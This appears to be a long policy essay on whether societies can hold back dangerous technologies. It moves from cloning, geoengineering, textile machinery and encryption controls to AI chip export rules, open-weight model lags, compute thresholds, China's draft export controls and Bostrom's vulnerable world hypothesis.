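Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys, so human cloning is probably feasible, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Sandberg attributes this to very low demand. The American case supports him, because no clinic there has cloned a baby even though Congress has never banned it. The Food and Drug Administration does, however, claim authority over any attempt.

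Demand is higher for editing the genes of embryos, which could prevent inherited diseases. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of embryo editing.

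Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can avoid doing so without editing, because a clinic can create several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. This removes much of the medical case for editing, but it doesn't help people who want changes that neither parent's genes can supply. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its methods on cells and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Restraint has limited embryo editing to a handful of children so far, but it depends on safety concerns that research could remove.

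### Geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. No country has tried it, though Heninger's case study of geoengineering (2023) puts the direct cost at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and the worldwide benefit at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

Opposition to solar geoengineering began among scientists, who treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. In 2006, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published an essay that took the idea seriously. By 2009, more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Outdoor experiments remained very difficult. British researchers called off a balloon test in 2012. Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, but environmental groups and the Sámi Council objected, and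 Harvard ended the project in 2024. Governments say they cannot use a method with unmeasured risks, while opponents block the experiments needed to measure those risks.

Resistance to geoengineering is weakening. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on the subject (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an appeal to end public funding for such work. The start-up Stardust has raised 75 million dollars to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). The taboo against geoengineering has delayed research by decades, but it could end after a few more hot years.

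### Machines and codes that got out

Britain tried but failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1719 and banned the export of cotton machinery in 1774, well before the early nineteenth-century date that Barnett and colleagues give for the ban. In 1789, Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States. A year later, he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. Other British mechanics built machines in France and Belgium, and smugglers shipped parts abroad. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on machinery in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell to foreigners.

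Slater's mill opened about twenty years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine it used. That is less than half the average lag that Comin and Hobijn found for new technologies reaching other countries, so the ban can't have slowed the Americans much. The law covered people as well as machines, but while customs officers could search crates for machinery, they had no way to check what a mechanic had memorized.

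Information leaked even more easily in the 1990s, when the American government tried to restrict strong encryption. It classed encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in eight days with borrowed computing time. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many values, far too many for any computer to try.

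In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decode calls with a key held in reserve, but hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000, the Clinton administration dropped most export controls on encryption.

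The controls delayed the use of strong encryption, although the government could not contain it. For several years, most people outside North America used web browsers with weak encryption. The controls also left a security flaw behind, because some websites still accepted the weakened keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

### Whether restraint needs a substitute

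Barnett and colleagues accept that people have resisted some technologies but think this proves little. They argue that a technology is easy to give up when an alternative works about as well and costs nearly as little. A country without reactors, for example, can burn coal or gas. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it.

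| Technology | Who wanted it | Possible substitute | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of governments | An ally's protection | Nine countries have them |
| Blinding lasers | A few armies | Guns, dazzling lasers | Stopped since the 1990s |
| Biological weapons | A few armies | Nuclear weapons, for some | Mostly stopped, with a huge violation |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Utilities, some governments | Fossil fuels, imported power | Stopped for 36 years, may return |
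| Human cloning | Very few people | Other fertility treatment | No known births |
| Embryo editing | Some families and companies | Embryo testing | A handful of births |
| Geoengineering | Some scientists and investors | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Delayed |
| British textile machinery | Foreign manufacturers | Hand spinning, British yarn | Delayed by twenty years at most |
| Strong encryption | Businesses, internet users | Weak encryption | Delayed by several years |

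The two clear failures fit the claim well. Hand spinners could not compete with Arkwright's machine, and nobody who wanted to keep a message secret was satisfied with a code a student could break. Most of the successes also fit, because people either had a tolerable alternative or did not much want the technology.

Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well than Barnett and colleagues suppose. If 31 to 38 governments took an interest and nine have the bomb, more than 70 per cent ended up without one. Some of these governments only considered a programme, so the figure overstates how much they gave up. But South Africa dismantled working bombs even though it had no powerful ally to protect it. Nobody prevented the invention, as Barnett and colleagues say, but they are wrong if they mean that every state that could benefit from a powerful weapon will get it.

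They grant that human cloning appears to be a real counterexample, but reply that its benefits come too slowly for it to be a test. Even a perfected method would need decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country a competitive advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. This is a good reply, because a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait a quarter of a century for the clones to finish their studies, and could not be sure that they would take up science. But it also means that cloning can't count as evidence for either side until much later this century. The same is true of most uses of embryo editing.

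In *Technocalvinism*, Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim as they argue for it. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and end by saying this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. Drago considers the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call the advantage decisive whenever people build a technology and deny that it was decisive whenever they don't.

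One way round this is to rate the advantage before looking at the outcome. Geoengineering would work quickly, since the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree within a year or so. It also has no cheap substitute, so by that standard somebody should have done it, or at least tested it. But the gain is worthwhile rather than overwhelming, since Heninger estimates that a large country would net around 10 billion dollars a year, or about 0.03 per cent of American national income.

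Challenge trials are a weak test for the same reason. They could have saved the world trillions of dollars within months, but the companies that made the vaccines would have kept very little of that. Korzekwa says this uncertainty about who stood to gain is the biggest reason to doubt that AI Impacts' cases show strong resistance to temptation. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives another example. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Most of those deaths are in poor countries, so drug companies had little reason to fight the ban.

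These cases show that people don't always build what would greatly benefit humanity. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think, and notes that nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect. But none of the cases shows people forgoing for long a technology that would have given its first users a quick and overwhelming gain that they could keep, so they have not refuted Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim so far.

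The link between restraint and substitutes supports fatalism less than fatalists think, because people can create substitutes. The American promise to defend South Korea was a substitute for a South Korean nuclear bomb, and the United States made it partly for that reason. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. If restraint works where substitutes exist, a government that wants to hold back a dangerous technology has a good reason to pay for a safer one that does the same job.

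### When a ban can work

Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found three conditions that help a ban succeed:

1. The technology requires large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
2. Few people want it, or nobody does.
3. There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and without being detected, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many parties are involved. Encryption in the 1990s met all three conditions.

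A ban can succeed without meeting every condition. A clinic could attempt human cloning in a few rooms, but hardly anyone wants it to. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but a uranium enrichment plant is big, costly and hard to hide. Biological weapons can be made without large buildings, so the ban on them relies mostly on lack of interest, and nothing stopped the Soviet government from developing them when it wanted to.

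The third condition explains some otherwise puzzling successes. In 2006, Congress barred American banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, rather than pursuing the sites around the world. This stopped a large American market from growing, though some gamblers found ways round it. Challenge trials similarly need the approval of an ethics board. Korzekwa notes that people blame such boards when something they approved goes wrong, but give them little credit when it goes well and rarely blame them for refusing. Such a board can turn down a trial even when it is worth billions of dollars to other people.

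Sandberg drew these conditions from the cases he reviewed, so they would be expected to fit those cases. Britain's machinery ban provides a small independent check, and it failed, as the conditions would suggest. Foreign manufacturers badly wanted the machines, a mechanic could carry the design in his head, and hundreds of workshops knew how to build them. The conditions are mixed for geoengineering. It requires a fleet of high-flying aircraft that everyone would notice, and a researcher found that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). But several large countries could afford it, and they answer to no higher authority.

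Sandberg adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself. Scientists usually work in the open and need grants, and companies fear lawsuits, whereas criminals are already breaking the law. Decades of drug prohibition left drugs widely available but sharply reduced scientific research on them. Bans are therefore more likely to prevent a technology's invention than to stop people from using one that already exists. Even so, Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, and he expects that someone will eventually develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide.

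### What the record leaves out

Both sides of this argument rely on a distorted record. Maas points out that people remember dangerous new weapons and the failure of attempts to control them, but largely forget technologies that nobody built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Some governments must also have considered weapons and dropped them without leaving a public record. *Technologies in Decline*, a volume of case studies, similarly criticizes scholars for paying far more attention to how technologies rise than to how they fall.

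When a state has turned down a weapon, people often assume in hindsight that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Maas thinks this is sometimes true, but that in a few cases governments held back because of risk, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure.

The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned project as restraint. The United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered bomber between 1946 and 1961. Kennedy cancelled it when long-range missiles could do the job and nobody had found a way to shield the crew without making the aircraft too heavy. Maas includes nuclear aircraft in his list and cites both risk and cost. He also includes early electric cars, arguing that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine, but weak lead-acid batteries better explain why electric cars lost out.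 Teller's bomb shouldn't count as restraint either, since it is hard to think of a target that would have required it.

A made-up example shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose governments considered 40 dangerous technologies. They built 20, gave up 10 that would have worked, and dropped 10 that would not. They showed restraint in 10 of the 30 cases where they had a real choice, or 33 per cent. Someone who remembers all 20 technologies that governments built, but only four of the 10 workable ones they gave up, will put the rate at 4 in 24, or 17 per cent. Someone who remembers every case but counts the unworkable projects as restraint will put it at 20 in 40, or 50 per cent.

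Nobody knows the true numbers, so a list of 160 candidates cannot show how common restraint is. It does show that restraint happens, though a few well-documented cases, such as South Africa giving up its nuclear bombs and Italy closing its reactors, are better evidence of that than a hundred doubtful ones. Maas claims only that states have shown more restraint than one would expect if they simply pursued their interests, and often more than people expected at the time. Kennedy's forecast supports the second claim.

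### Conditions that are weak for AI

Maas names three conditions that seem to have helped actors hold back a technology voluntarily, and finds all of them absent or weaker for AI. The first is long development with an uncertain reward and no profit along the way. A government that stops halfway to a nuclear bomb gives up no income, but AI companies earn money from every model they release. The second is firm control by a single institution, which can end the project with one decision. An army could cancel its own aircraft, but several companies in at least two countries are building frontier models. The third is public aversion, which did much to stop nuclear power in Italy and Germany. Public opinion is the easiest of the three to change, and Maas was writing in August 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

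He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible, though he does not conclude that restraint is hopeless. He suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties, for instance at how officials perceive AI and where investment in computer hardware goes.

Korzekwa expects social norms to matter for AI as they did for nuclear power and medicine, but he notes that the taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. He also points out that the risks of most earlier technologies grew with the amount people built. For someone worried about nuclear waste, two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so preventing half of them does half the good. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a policy that limited AI as much as past policies limited nuclear power would not be enough.

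## Can the spread of advanced AI be contained?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its AI division, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023, with Michael Bhaskar) that containment looks impossible but that people have to achieve it anyway. He defines containment as the power to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology at any stage, through engineering, law, company rules or culture. His "containment problem" is that technologies tend to spread widely and then have effects that nobody foresaw or can control.

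Suleyman treats proliferation as the default because demand and falling costs reinforce each other, as they did with solar panels. States that fear their rivals, companies that want profits and scientists who want credit also drive it. He cites Ottoman restrictions on printing and Tokugawa controls on guns as attempts at containment that eventually failed. Nuclear weapons are his partial exception, because they are hard and expensive to build and governments have spent decades trying to limit them.

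He still calls containment necessary because AI and synthetic biology could let small groups do damage that once required an army. He fears a catastrophe if governments fail to control these technologies, and a surveillance state if they respond by watching everyone. He offers ten proposals for avoiding both, from safety research to treaties, including using choke points in the supply of advanced chips to buy time.

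Bill Gates, who has called *The Coming Wave* his favourite book on AI, found this agenda ambitious enough for the problem but acknowledged that readers might wonder whether it could be done in time. Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a goal. They argue that too many people already know how to build capable models, and that confining AI to a few companies would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse, for instance by fixing software faster.

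Suleyman's argument has a gap, because the need for containment does not make it possible. His history also over-represents technologies that spread, which is the bias Maas warned about. Suleyman has not practised restraint himself. In November 2025 he announced a Microsoft team to build superintelligence, though he says it must stay under human control. But he is right to look for choke points. A developer of frontier models needs chips, data centres, methods and skilled people, and produces a trained model that others may be able to copy. Each of these spreads in a very different way.

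### Chips

Advanced chips are the easiest input to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones using machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese manufacturers have to use older equipment, which makes comparable chips slower and more expensive to produce.

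The United States has used this position since 7 October 2022, when its rule on advanced chips for China took effect, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The rule limited the chips' performance, and Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker ones for Chinese customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these. Washington tightened the limits a year after the rule took effect, then partly loosened them in January 2026, when the Commerce Department began to consider sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia's newer and faster chips stayed off limits.

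Smuggling has weakened the controls. Chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 chips in its main training cluster that year, so smuggling on this scale could supply one or two leading laboratories, but not a whole economy. In July 2026, the White House accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

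It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but notes that Chinese companies are finding ways round them. China has had only about a tenth of the world's AI compute since 2022, which suggests that the controls limit how much computing power it has, although Chinese demand and investment also affect that share. Their effect on the quality of China's best models, which trail American ones by a few months, is less obvious. Nobody knows how large that gap would have been without controls, and if the accusation against Moonshot is true, its progress is better evidence of weak enforcement than of chips mattering little.

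Export controls also have a drawback for the country that imposes them. Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, and those purchases fund the experience that makes Huawei's chips better. The United States may therefore gain a larger lead now but have less power to restrict China's access to chips later.

### Data centres

A data centre is much harder to hide than a chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind xAI used needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and cooling equipment that researchers can recognise in satellite photographs. Epoch AI tracks the largest American sites using such photographs and building permits. A government that wanted to know who was training a very large model could start by asking its own electricity companies which customers use that much power.

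A government that can locate a data centre may still be unable to control who uses it. A company that cannot import chips can rent them over the internet from another country. Developers can also divide a training run among several smaller sites, though the connections between them slow it down. These methods can avoid detection or an export rule, but both still require somebody to own tens of thousands of advanced chips.

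Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they occupy 1.4 terabytes. Sixteen H200 chips can hold them with enough memory left to run the model. Controls on hardware therefore limit who can train a frontier model much more than who can run one.

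### Trained models

Those 1.4 terabytes would also fit on a portable drive. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model, add safeguards and close accounts. It gives up all of this when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and as Constantin notes, nobody can recall the copies.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the developer Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several tests, to the day its weights became public.

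| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

These figures cover two and a half years and show no clear trend. The lag also grows every day until the next release, so the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon can easily buy American chips, yet its model was further behind than Moonshot's, so the lag must depend on much more than access to hardware.

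Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the report finds, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. For hacking and other computer security work, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months. The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* uses different benchmarks for different periods, because a test that was hard enough to separate models in 2023 may be too easy for all of them now.

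Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with the leaders in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because developers of open models learn a lot from the leaders and would lose this advantage as the gap closed.

All these comparisons leave out models that laboratories keep private, so the real frontier is further ahead than any of them suggests. But they give a rough idea of how long a closed laboratory's caution alone can protect the public. If a company finds a dangerous ability in its newest model and restricts access, other people will probably be able to download something similar in two to seven months. That is long enough for software companies to repair many of the flaws such a model finds, but much too short to redesign a power grid.

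A government could lengthen the delay by stopping open releases. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped Chinese laboratories, which have released most of the best open-weight models.

### Moonshot's partial restraint

A company can release a model openly and still try to limit its hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model in October 2026, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

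Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a similar version it had trained without them. Each had to find and exploit flaws in real software in a controlled environment. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0 per cent, so the cuts doubled the number of failures. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent. The released version still improved on that by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 for the version without the cuts, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain.

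The likely reason is that hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and work out why it fails already has much of the skill needed to find a flaw that an attacker could use. Developers can filter out training material on writing attacks, but removing the model's understanding of software would ruin the product. Other people can also train a downloaded model further, and some may restore abilities that Moonshot removed.

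According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they could not already get. Moonshot met its aim in that narrow sense. It still led the open-weight field on general ability a month later, in a fiercely competitive market, which suggests that this kind of restraint puts a developer at little disadvantage. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations to inspect old software that nobody else maintains. This benefit makes it harder to say whether the release did harm overall.

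### How falling costs erode a compute threshold

Many rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. California's law on frontier models, for example, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer knows before training starts whether the rule will apply. But as methods improve, the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

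Suppose that a model has some dangerous ability and that training it takes exactly 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that most laboratories used in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. The training run therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost 139 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. If *t* is the number of months that have passed, the compute needed to train a model with the same ability is:

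10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8)

Suppose also that the price of each operation halves every two years as chips improve.

| Years later | Operations needed | Cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | $35 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | $8.7 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | $540,000 |

The computation needed to train the dangerous model falls below the threshold almost at once. After four years, a small company could afford to train it, and a regulator would have to set the threshold 64 times lower to cover it. Even at the slowest rate in the range, a halving every fourteen months, training the model would take only about 3 × 10^25 operations after two years. A lower threshold would also cover a growing number of small developers, most of them harmless.

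Compute thresholds still have a use. The largest training runs grow every year, so a fixed threshold continues to cover the newest and most capable models, which nobody yet understands. But it does not stop a known ability from spreading. Defenders may be able to cope with an old ability if they have much better models by the time it becomes cheap, as banks cope with password-cracking tools that would have alarmed them in the 1990s. A better model may not help, however, if the ability lets one person cause a pandemic.

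### Methods and people

Costs fall because methods improve, and methods are hard to contain. Many of the most important, including the transformer, have been published. Laboratories now publish less, but a competitor can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. OpenAI showed its first model that reasons at length in September 2024 and kept the details secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how the company had trained it. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude.

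Efforts to keep a technology secret can reveal it. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear chain reactions. As Nick Bostrom describes it, few would listen unless Szilard explained the danger, but explaining it spread the idea. American and British physicists eventually stopped publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from their journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

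Practical skill spreads more slowly than ideas because much of what people learn by keeping a large training run going for months never appears in papers. Only a few thousand people have this experience, and laboratories compete for them with enormous pay packages. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so they can move between its laboratories and take their knowledge with them.

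China has tried to stop skilled people from taking technology abroad, as Britain did in the eighteenth century, but through its security review of foreign investment. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous for its AI agent in the spring of 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta agreed to buy it for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Samuel Slater only had to board a ship, but a modern start-up has owners, contracts and business at home that a government can act against. Beijing could therefore block the sale, although the engineers kept their knowledge.

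### China's draft export controls

The Manus affair helped prompt a broader policy. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export control list. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require permission to export the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned technologies include technology for generating malicious software, models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and advanced agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

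According to 荣, the draft would require permission for a large model that met any one of three tests: training that used at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the ten best in the world. The third test avoids the problem of falling costs, because there will always be ten best models. But a dangerous model would stop meeting it once enough better ones appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous. The draft also covers agents, including systems in which at least 60 can work together efficiently.

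The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, because the controls cover transfers of technology, not access to services. The controls would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. 荣 says DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the ten best models, would be exempt because its weights are already online. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the controls would apply to it.

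Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it was published. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. So Beijing is allowing open releases and promises simplified licences for them, while making sure that it could stop them.

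Open-weight models spread beyond control because any laboratory could release one whenever it liked. If China's best laboratories have to seek approval first, the government can refuse, and this may turn out to matter more than anything else in the draft. According to AsiaOne, Reuters had already reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. An approval requirement would give a future government in Beijing the legal means to hold back open models if it became frightened of what they could do.

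But preventing misuse is only part of the commerce ministry's stated purpose, and each country's export controls are aimed mainly at the other. The United States limits the chips that reach China, and China limits the technology that leaves the country. Neither country's export rules stop its own laboratories from building more powerful models. Stopping them would take domestic laws or agreements between the two governments. Export controls can change who has advanced AI and when, and they may speed up development if each government takes the other's controls as a sign that it is in a race.

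### What full containment would cost

No measure so far contains a technology completely, but for most technologies partial containment is good enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if it were not. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

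Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, because students would rediscover it, nor could they confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks people avoided this because they were lucky that physics did not work this way, not because of any policy.

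Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The default condition is the world as it is now, and it has three features. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People have many different motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

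Advanced chips are still hard to obtain, more like uranium than glass. But a given AI capability gets cheaper over time, which makes AI more like a technology that needs only common materials such as glass and batteries. This is why the hypothesis is relevant to AI. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause destruction would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a disaster with a new technology. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. Halving the group then makes a difference only if the required number lies between the group's new size and its old one. That interval covers about 0.3 (log₁₀ 2) of the scale's four powers of ten, or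 7.5 per cent.

He concludes that a general solution would need both policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to make every state comply. For the policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or a police unit. This would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would also be needed because the policing would not stop states from attacking each other or refusing to police their own citizens.

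Such a system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days before it was needed. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He grants that even this would make oppression more likely. A tyrant could use it to prevent any rebellion, and if a bad ideology took hold in a world government, no other country would exist to show that things could be done better. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth this risk.

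### Objections to Bostrom's remedies

The surveillance would have to be extremely accurate. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,200 people today. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8.2 million of them, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even then, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand, and there would be almost no examples of the crime to base its predictions on.

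The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing balls at random from an urn. The comparison implies that people can only react to what comes out, but he argues that technologies develop in steps and depend on one another. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. He compares this to the way a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. This approach seems right for dangers that follow from known science, such as making an existing virus more contagious. It would not have helped anyone foresee the atomic bomb in 1930, because physicists had not yet discovered the neutron. A good map would also help people who wanted to develop the dangerous technologies.

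Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule produces some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, Bostrom's remedy would create some of the people it is meant to stop. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, however, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk only about as much as halving it would lower it. The novel is also weak evidence. The better argument against total surveillance is the harm it would do to everyone else.

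In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world with a friendly one, in which catastrophic inventions are extremely unlikely even without stronger policing or governance. He suggests that many disputes about AI risk come down to which of these worlds people think they live in. But he points out that the answer depends partly on circumstances, not just on physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends on how much immunity people already have. Societies can therefore make their world less vulnerable by working on defences. Nielsen wants to do this while keeping liberal institutions, and suggests that governments could tax AI companies for the dangers they create, much as a carbon tax charges for pollution.

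Bostrom also describes cheaper measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Someone with a freely downloaded AI model and a design for a virus would still have to get the DNA from one of these companies, which could refuse the order. Attacks on computers have no such physical step, so defence against them depends mainly on how fast people find and fix software flaws.

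## Can AI development be slowed or redirected on purpose?

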